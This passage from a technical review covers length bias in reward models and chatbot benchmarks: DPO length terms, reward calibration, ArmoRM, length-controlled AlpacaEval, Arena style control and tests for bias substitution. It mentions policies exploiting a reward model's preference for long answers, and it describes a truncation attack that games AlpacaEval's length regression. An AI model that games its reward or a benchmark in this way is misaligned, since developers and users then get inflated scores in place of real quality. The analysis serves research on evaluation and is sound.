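| DPO, ordinary | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
| DPO, length penalty | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
| DPO, fitted curve | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

The fitted curve did better in all four comparisons, although no single gain is decisive because the standard errors are nearly 2 points. It also scored higher than the ordinary reward model on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation (4.82 against 4.44 out of 10 with Qwen).

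The method's weakness is its thoroughness, since it can also remove the deserved penalty on incomplete answers mentioned earlier.

### While the policy trains

The simplest correction charges the policy for each token. Singhal and colleagues used

$$R' = R + \Big(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{N}\Big)\,s$$

where N is a length that answers shouldn't exceed and s is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards. Every extra token costs s/N. Scaling by s keeps the penalty in proportion to the rewards, which have no natural unit.

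On RLCD, the penalty cut the mean answer length from 94 to 72 tokens, still above the starting model's 59. Simulated judges preferred the penalised policy's answers to the standard policy's only 44% of the time, although those judges may also favour longer answers. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed because the reward did not rise. Singhal and colleagues tried several variants, including a penalty only beyond a threshold, and saw similar failures. If most of the available reward comes from length, a penalty that cancels that reward leaves the policy with little to learn.

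They also tried ignoring answers over a length limit when updating the policy. This worked only on WebGPT, where it cut the mean length from 230 to 127 tokens and scored 48% against the standard policy.

A charge per token assumes that each token is equally unnecessary, whatever the prompt calls for and whatever the extra words contain.

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, so Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put it into the training objective. They add a cost of α per token, so that the policy should maximise

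$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. Solving for the best policy and rearranging, as in ordinary DPO, gives the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins:

$$P = \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r)} + \alpha|y_c| - \alpha|y_r|\Big)$$

The last two terms are new. They treat part of a long answer's win as an effect of its length, so the policy learns less from that pair. With α = 0.01 and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the new terms add 1. At the start of training, when the two logarithms are zero, P is therefore 73%, and the push toward the chosen answer is proportional to the remaining 27%. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the push is proportional to 73%. Without the new terms, it would be proportional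 to 50% in both cases.

The right α is the amount by which each extra token raises an answer's reward without making the answer better. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, and the usual difference in length is 100 tokens, α should be about 0.004. But a developer who estimates α from ordinary pairs will include the value of useful detail in it. Park and colleagues report better length-controlled performance.

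Apart from any imbalance in the labels, DPO can favour length because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Making every token 1% more probable adds about 1 to the total for a 100-token answer and about 4 for a 400-token answer, which raises the implicit reward by about 0.1 and 0.4 when β is 0.1. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and changes how the likelihood of an answer enters the objective. It reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter. Zhao and colleagues describe another 2024 method, SamPO by Lu and colleagues, as normalising the comparison per token.

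These changes to the likelihood address a different problem from Park's term, so a developer may need both. Neither helps with best-of-n selection, because it doesn't train the policy.

### After the reward model has scored the answers

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, a developer could average the rewards of all answers of similar length, but would have to decide how similar is similar enough. Huang and colleagues instead fit a weighted straight line around each length, using a fixed fraction of the dataset and giving the nearest answers the most weight. The lines together form a smooth curve b, and the calibrated reward is

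$$r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(\text{length})$$

If a 1,200-character answer has a reward of 3.1 and the curve at that length is 2.6, the calibrated reward is 0.5. A 500-character answer with a reward of 2.4, where the curve is at 1.7, has a calibrated reward of 0.7 and now ranks above the longer answer. The method needs no labels and no access to the reward model's internals.

The method assumes that the bias changes slowly with length and that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If they aren't, the curve also reflects real differences in quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results for the method on RewardBench. It raised the accuracy of FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, from 86.7% to 90.1%, but lowered the accuracy of GRM, a smaller model with less length bias to begin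 with, from 89.0% to 88.7%.

The curve is also fitted to answers pooled across prompts, and Fein and colleagues warn that such a correction may not hold for choices between answers to the same prompt. The four invented answers from the section on measurement show why. Their rewards rise with length overall, but on each prompt the shorter answer scores 1 point higher. A straight line fitted to the four points rises by 0.0092 per token, and subtracting it widens the shorter answer's lead to 1.46 on prompt A and 1.92 on prompt B. The calibration is meant to remove a preference for long answers, but here it would strengthen an existing preference for short ones.

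Fein and colleagues avoid fitting length to reward. They look for length in the reward model's internal features, using pairs of correct solutions to the same GSM8K problem, one concise and one verbose. The difference between the average features of the verbose solutions and those of the concise ones gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. From the features h of any new answer, they then subtract the part that lies along p:

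$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · h, the correction changes it by −(w · p)(p · h). The size and sign of the change therefore depend on how the reward model weights p. Suppose a verbose answer lies 2 units further along p than a concise one. If w · p is 0.3, the verbose answer loses 0.6 of reward relative to the concise one, but it gains 0.6 if the model penalises wordiness and w · p is −0.3. A length penalty can't adjust in this way unless someone first works out whether the model favours or penalises length.

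The results fit that account. The old DeBERTa model's pooled rank correlation with length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The correlation for the Skywork Llama model, which had penalised verbose solutions, rose slightly from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

This correction assumes that the reward model represents length mostly along one direction and that the verbose versions differ from the concise ones only in wordiness. Fein and colleagues note that some models spread the same bias over several directions. The choice of examples also matters, and for open-ended AlpacaEval prompts they built a new direction instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Removing a direction for sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right.

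Shinoda and colleagues adjust individual neurons, the separate numbers that a network computes on its way to a score. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they correlated every neuron's activation with five surface features: length in characters, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations and fixed them at their median values. The reward model then compares two answers as

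$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

where m* stands for the fixed neurons. In causal terms this is a controlled direct effect, the effect that remains when a mediator can't vary.

The adjustment changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX, mostly in the early layers. On FsfairX it did almost nothing about length:

| RewardBench accuracy | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
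|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM, adjusted | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX, adjusted | 95.3% | 78.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off between the two columns as the method's main strength. But with FsfairX, a 17-point gap remains, so the method made little correction that could have caused a trade-off. They suggest that the tuning selected too few neurons for that model.

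Policies did seem to benefit. When GRM labelled the training pairs for a Llama model, the adjustment raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, although the answers stayed about the same length (2,201 characters against 2,193). The gain may come more from better labels in general than from less length bias.

### Taking verbosity out of each named attribute

All the corrections so far act on a single reward. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which instead scores answers on 19 named objectives, including honesty, safety and verbosity. A second, small network sets the weight of each objective based on the prompt. ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it appeared.

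If several of the objectives rise with verbosity, a weighted sum of them will reward wordiness several times over. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores,

$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{verbosity}$$

and sets each λ_k so that the adjusted score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference set of answers. With the ordinary correlation coefficient, λ_k is the slope from regressing attribute k on verbosity. An attribute that has nothing to do with verbosity stays as it was, and one that overlaps heavily with it changes a lot.

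Based on the correlations between helpfulness and verbosity given earlier, the adjustment would remove about 7% of the variance in helpfulness in HelpSteer and less than 1% in HelpSteer2. It would remove about half the variance in an attribute that had a correlation of 0.7 with verbosity, as complexity might.

This is more precise than NVIDIA's single weight of −0.4 on verbosity, which penalises wordy answers by the same amount whichever scores their wordiness had raised. It also keeps the attributes readable, because a developer can compare each score before and after the correction. But it doesn't separate the other attributes from one another. In HelpSteer, taking verbosity out of both helpfulness and correctness would only lower their correlation from 0.85 to about 0.84, so dividing weight between them would still be difficult.

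The subtraction also removes credit for detail to the extent that the verbosity score reflects detail, as in the worked example with detail and padding. Because it corrects for predicted verbosity rather than measured length, the resulting scores can still be somewhat related to length.

Weighting the scores by prompt can also reintroduce a correlation with verbosity. If every adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity over the reference set, so does any sum of them with fixed weights, but a sum whose weights vary by prompt may not. For example, adjusted helpfulness might rise with verbosity on essay prompts and fall with it on factual questions, so that the two trends cancel over the reference set. If the second network gives helpfulness a high weight only on essay prompts, the final reward will rise with verbosity on those prompts.

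*reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, reports ArmoRM's final rewards on 95 pairs of answers used to test verbosity. The rewards within a pair differed by 0.05 on average, in the middle of ArmoRM's range of 0.02 to 0.10 across the qualities tested. ArmoRM therefore still distinguishes these answers about as strongly as it does the answers used to test other qualities. This doesn't show that the adjustment failed, because the pairs may differ in more than wordiness.

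### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the developer can change. A developer who can only see a reward model's scores has to use calibration or a penalty, while one about to train a new model can use any of these methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | Plenty of preference pairs | Which pairs train the reward model | Long answers mostly win through rater bias |
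| Random pairing | Preference pairs | Adds pairs with an off-topic answer | As a cheap first step before training |
| Small model that absorbs the bias | A second, smaller reward model | What the main model learns from each pair | The bias is easy to learn but hard to measure |
| Causal regularisation | Length bins and large batches | The distribution of rewards at each length | Both the average and the spread of rewards vary with length |
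| Bias fitting | A small extra network | The average reward at each length | The relation between length and reward is curved |
| Penalty per token | A chosen penalty | The reward during policy training | Short answers matter more than the best possible ones |
| Length term in DPO | A chosen cost per token | How much the policy learns from long and short winners | There is no separate reward model |
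| Post-hoc calibration | Scores and lengths for many answers | The finished score | Only the scores are available and the prompts are similar |
| Removing a length direction | Concise and verbose versions of the same answers, access to internal features | The features behind the score | The reward model may favour or penalise length |
| Adjusting neurons | A validation set, access to internal features | A small share of the neurons | Several surface features need a light correction |
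| Adjusting each attribute for verbosity | Separate scores, including one for verbosity | Every named attribute | The attributes must stay separate and readable |

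## Comparing models with length held equal

A judge that favours long answers distorts rewards and also comparisons between finished models. If a developer trains two models and one writes twice as much, their win rates alone don't show which is better. The length-controlled win rates in the last two sections are meant to correct for this. They come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions chosen to resemble what people ask a chatbot. The model under test and a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A GPT-4 Turbo judge then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of those probabilities.

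AlpacaEval's designers at first did not correct for length because people had also tended to prefer longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it became clear that developers could raise their models' scores a lot by making them write more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

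### The regression

They first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the tested model's general lead over the baseline. In the length term, ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ_m is how strongly the judge responds to length for this model. The instruction term accounts for two things: some instructions are harder for the baseline than others (γ_x), and the tested model may have different strengths (ψ).

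The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each further increase in length matters less. Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero.

| Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.46 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 69% |

The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all the instructions:

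$$\text{WR}_{LC} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

In the example, if the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its raw win rate is 66% and its length-controlled win rate is 55%. Both are above 50%, but length accounts for most of the model's raw lead.

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and if A beats B 55% of the time, B beats A 45% of the time. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models, and then fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

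### Evidence that the control works

To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues told six models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible without leaving out anything necessary.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Controlled, concise | Controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
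| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

On the raw score, Mixtral prompted to be verbose beats GPT-4 Turbo prompted to be concise, 24.6% to 22.9%. With length controlled, GPT-4 Turbo leads by almost 19 points. Controlling for length also reduced how much a model's score varied between prompts, from about 25% of the score to 10%, averaged over the models.

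The improvement varies by model, though. For GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, the control removes most of the prompt's effect. For Claude 2.1, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts shrinks only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly in points, although it shrinks relative to the score. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model told to give more detail will probably add some useful facts. The experiment can't separate the value of those facts from length bias that the regression missed.

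The other evidence is closer agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 when length was held equal. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

Controlling for length changed some models' rankings a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers 56% as long as the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. A Mistral model trained by Snorkel, which used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, wrote 28% more than the baseline. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it lost eight places. Open models that had gone through preference training generally lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues think the developers of these models may have been exploiting AlpacaEval's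 length bias. That fits the pattern, but training on biased preference data would produce long answers even if nobody was aiming for the leaderboard.

### Truncated answers

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. This estimate is biased if the shorter answers are also worse for other reasons.

Suppose someone keeps 40 good answers out of a model's 805, each about as long as the baseline's, and cuts the other 765 down to a few characters. The model wins 36 of the 40 and loses all the other comparisons, for a raw win rate of 4.5%. Because nearly all the losses are short answers, a regression could easily attribute them to length rather than quality and predict a win rate near 90% at equal length.

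Dubois and colleagues tried this attack on answers from GPT-4. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the length-controlled win rate without any safeguard was 25.9%. Length and quality are collinear here, as helpfulness and correctness were earlier, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed to the losses. The safeguard is a mild penalty on the size of φ_m, like the one in ridge regression, so that the regression explains as much as possible with the model term before using length. With the penalty, the attack scored 12.2%, and ordinary models' scores barely changed.

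That is still more than three times the raw score. But untruncated answers from the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard got controlled win rates of 30% or more (the baseline version gets 50% by definition), so nobody would gain by truncating answers this crudely.

The penalty can also work against the correction. Consider a model whose answers are always at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh is then always between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is practically a constant, and the regression can't tell it from the model term. All three of these fits predict the same raw win rate:

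| Model term | Length coefficient | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 69% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

Penalising the length coefficient favours the last row, which gives the model full credit for its length. The regression can control for length only if some of the model's answers are about as long as the baseline's. If a model always writes much more than the baseline, a careful developer would plot the length differences before trusting its controlled score.

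### Stratifying and normalising

There are simpler ways to hold length equal. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those on which the model wrote more than the baseline and those on which it wrote less, and gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{WR}_{LB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_{\text{longer}} + W_{\text{shorter}}\big)$$

If a model writes more than the baseline on 605 instructions and wins 60% of them, and writes less on 200 and wins 40% of those, its raw win rate is 55%. Its balanced win rate, the average of the two groups' rates, is 50%. Calculating the balanced rate requires no regression and no assumption about the shape of the length effect. However, an answer three words longer than the baseline's counts the same as one three times as long. The two groups also count equally even when one is small, so if the model had written less on only ten instructions, those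 ten would determine half of its score.

The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. A logistic curve worked best of the functions that Dubois and colleagues tried. The normalised rate is easy to compute, but it isn't a proper win rate, because the two models' rates may not add up to 100%. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and the formula divides A's score by 1.2 for being longer and B's by 0.8 for being shorter. A then gets 67% and B gets 25%, which add up to 92%.

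| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread between concise and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The balanced win rate handles truncation badly for the reason just given. The score rises 40.8 points, from 3.7% to 44.5%, which is what the formula gives if the model loses on nearly every truncated answer and wins on about 89% of the few in the other group. Normalising is less affected by truncation than the regression and is only slightly worse otherwise. The regression's lead over the raw win rate had a p-value of 0.07, so its 0.02 lead over normalising could well be chance. The better reasons to prefer the regression are that prompting changes its scores less and that they are easier to interpret.

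### Is equal length the right comparison?

All three methods treat length as an unwanted mediator, so they can remove credit for useful detail, just as corrections to a reward model can. Fitting a separate length coefficient for each model can have the slightly perverse effect of penalizing useful detail more than padding. Suppose two models both write more than the baseline. If one pads its answers and the judge doesn't favor the longer ones, its coefficient is near zero and the control leaves its score almost unchanged. If the other uses the extra words well, its longer answers win more often, so its coefficient is large and it loses a good part of its lead.

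A controlled win rate is also hypothetical. The June 2023 GPT-4's 30.2% is an estimate of how it would have done if its answers had been nearly twice as long and otherwise just as good, but its users got the shorter answers. Someone choosing a model for a product should probably look at both scores, because the product will show people the answers as they are. The controlled score is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change in training did anything besides make the model write more.

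The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena is weaker evidence than it looks, because the voters there also tend to pick the longer answer. If their votes contain a length bias, a benchmark can match them better by keeping some of that bias. Correcting for length raised the correlation, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers distorted its ranking more than the voters' preference distorted theirs. But a partial correction might have raised the correlation further, so the rise doesn't show that removing the whole preference was right.

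### Style control on human votes

The obvious next step is to correct the votes themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced style control five months after the AlpacaEval leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues analysed. Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each model has a strength β. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

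$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big) \qquad z_s = \text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{s,A} - f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A} + f_{s,B}}\Big)$$

Here f_s counts one feature (tokens, lists, headers or passages in bold). Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalising, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients γ_s together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

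Unlike AlpacaEval's, this regression uses the same length coefficient for every model, so the same extra length lowers a model's score by the same amount whether it is padding or explanation.

The table gives the coefficients for different sets of features. The last row comes from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a refit from April 2025 that also controls for emoji and for how positive the answer sounds.

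| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emoji and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

With length and formatting fitted together, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, while an answer one unit ahead on lists wins just under 51%. In the 2025 refit, negative tone had the largest coefficient in magnitude after length, at −0.043, less than a fifth the size of length's.

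Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, from 0.111 to 0.031. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the regression without length attributed some of length's effect to lists. This is the omitted-variable bias described earlier. By its formula, the drop of 0.080, about a third of length's coefficient of 0.249, suggests that an answer one unit ahead on lists was probably about a third of a unit longer, with the other formatting held constant.

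Controlling for formatting, by contrast, lowers length's coefficient by only 7%. The correlation between length and formatting is the same in both cases, but formatting has so little effect of its own that leaving it out barely inflates length's estimated effect. Voters' apparent preference for lists may therefore be mostly a preference for long answers.

The size of a coefficient doesn't determine how far a particular model moves, which also depends on how unusual the model's style is. These are some of the changes in overall rank from 2024:

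| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for length raises Claude 3 Opus two places and controlling for formatting raises it eight, even though length has by far the larger coefficient. Presumably its answers had much less formatting than those of competing models but weren't much shorter. Part of the gain from controlling for formatting disappears when length is also controlled for, because the formatting coefficients include some of the effect of length when length is left out.

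Style control shares the main weakness of the AlpacaEval regression. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that, on a reasoning question for example, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Some of the 0.249 length coefficient therefore reflects good reasoning. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would avoid this problem.

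### Longer answers and longer waits

In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, launched a second leaderboard based on human votes. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company asks users of its chat application to compare two answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. The remaining 13% are ties, if it makes no difference which answer is on the left.

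The ranking controls for length, formatting and loading time. People preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign that the model is thinking hard, but adds that an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

Length is a likely candidate, since a long answer usually takes longer to load. The rank changes fit this idea:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | All three |
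|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Controlling only for loading time drops the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. It ranks third both with length alone controlled and with all three controls. If loading time had much effect of its own, a slow model should have stayed lower with all three. Loading time seems to have been a proxy for length when it was the only control, as lists were on Chatbot Arena. This is an inference from the ranks, which are coarse, because Scale AI's report gives rankings and scores but no style coefficients.

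The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without the control. Whether it or GPT-5 Chat should rank first depends on whether the extra length of Gemini's answers helped the people who voted for it, and the regression assumes that it didn't.

### Which evaluations are still in use

Style control is now a routine part of the rankings on Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena's *FAQ* lists style control among its methods, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without it.

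Most of Arena's leaderboards seem to use the style-controlled version by default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, which implies that the other rankings had kept style control. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when the same company's model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

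The choice of ranking can change the order of the top models considerably. On Arena's Elo scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249 equals 43 points per unit of extra length. In a recent Arena text ranking without style control, the first and tenth models were 35 points apart. A model's answers would have to be much longer than its rivals' to average a full unit of extra length, but a third of a unit would be enough to move the model several places. The coefficients come from votes in 2024 and 2025, and voters may respond differently to the length of newer models' answers.

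Length-controlled AlpacaEval remains common in research on length corrections. Zhao and colleagues (2025) and Shinoda and colleagues (2026) both used it to compare versions of fairly small models. It suits that purpose because the models' scores were well away from the ends of the scale, where win rates hardly change.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval is less suited to ranking the strongest models of 2026. Its baseline dates from November 2023, and a win rate against a much weaker opponent has little room left to rise. Suppose one model leads another by 0.3 in log-odds, the units of the model term. If the weaker model is level with the baseline, their win rates are 50% and 57%, a gap of about three standard errors with 805 instructions. If the weaker model already wins 95% of the time, the other wins 96%, and the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. The judge is also a GPT-4 Turbo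 model, so it has to grade answers from far more capable models.

The evidence from Dubois and colleagues can't show how crowded the top of the scale has become. In their March 2024 ranking, the best model after the baseline was Claude 3 Opus at 40.4%, which left plenty of room above it. The correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena applies to that generation of models, so a developer who wants to use AlpacaEval on current ones would need to measure it again.

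## Testing whether a length correction worked

A drop in the correlation between reward and length to nearly zero on a test set is weak evidence that a correction worked, because most corrections are designed to reduce that correlation. Post-hoc calibration, for example, subtracts a curve fitted to reward and length, so a low correlation on the same answers mainly confirms that the developer did the subtraction properly.

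The test set also contains existing answers, while a policy trained on the corrected reward will write new ones. Once extra words stop raising the reward, training favours whatever else raises it, such as a more confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Their preprint analyses what can happen when a developer removes one bias from a reward, and includes a training experiment in which removing the length bias did harm.

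### Possible outcomes

The test compares two policies trained from the same model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether true quality improved and whether any unwanted feature other than length changed. A feature is unwanted if changing it alone does not affect true quality.

| Outcome | True quality | Other unwanted features |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | No change |
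| Improvement with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | No change | No change |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version will help. Or length may carry useful information, in which case every version does some harm. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the training at several partial strengths to find out which cause applies.

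The second cause applies to the earlier example of detail and padding, where raters ignore length. If detail and padding are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, subtracting the full 0.2 × length removes 80% of the improvement in true quality that training would have produced. Subtracting half as much removes 40%, so no partial correction is better than leaving the reward uncorrected.

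A length correction fitted to human judgements may also have different side effects from one fitted to a language model's judgements, even if each brings the correlation with length to zero on its own data.

### Why test scores can't separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish between real improvement, improvement with a side effect, replacement of one bias with another, and overcorrection. The result covers accuracy, correlation with length and any combination of such scores, and it holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

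The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the test set but have different outcomes. Every answer has three features, called length, confidence and usefulness. True quality is usefulness alone. The reward model adds up all three features, and the correction subtracts length. The features are uncorrelated in the test set. The four cases differ only in the starting model, whose answers might, for example, sound more confident when shorter.

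With normally distributed features, the formula for the best policy has a simple consequence. Training moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. If every feature has a variance of 1, taking length out of the reward therefore changes the average of feature j by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}$$

where ρ_j is the feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers. The table gives the four cases for β = 1.

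| Outcome | Correlation of confidence with length | Correlation of usefulness with length | Change in confidence | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Improvement with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

None of these correlations appears in the test set, so nothing measured there can reveal them.

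In the paper's version, confidence correlates positively with length, so it falls when the correction shortens answers. The definition of bias substitution counts a change in either direction. A correction that made answers shorter and less overconfident could therefore count as bias substitution if quality stayed the same, although most developers would be pleased with it. The direction of each change is worth checking as well as the label.

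The proof uses normal distributions and a simple sum only to make the calculation easy, but it does need a test set that differs from the starting model's own answers. If the test answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by e^(reward/β), as in the formula for the best policy. This works poorly when training leads to answers that the starting model hardly ever wrote.

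The theorem shows only that test scores can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for policy training. So RewardBench accuracy was a useful guide to answer quality, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

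A companion theorem states that measuring true quality and every unwanted feature in the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the measurements are difficult to make.

Scores that depend only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, all rankings stay the same, but training acts as if β had doubled. In the earlier table of padded answers, halving a reward gap of 0.2 lowers the padded answer's share from 94% to 58% at β = 0.04. A developer might think the correction had removed half of a length bias, when it had only made training weaker. Comparing the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction would reveal the change in scale.

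### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

For their training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues took the small Llama model and the Skywork reward model mentioned earlier and added a penalty for length:

$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge reduces the reward by 0.8. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sampled four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

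They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without offering choices. For each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right, and a Claude model judged whether the answer matched the known one.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
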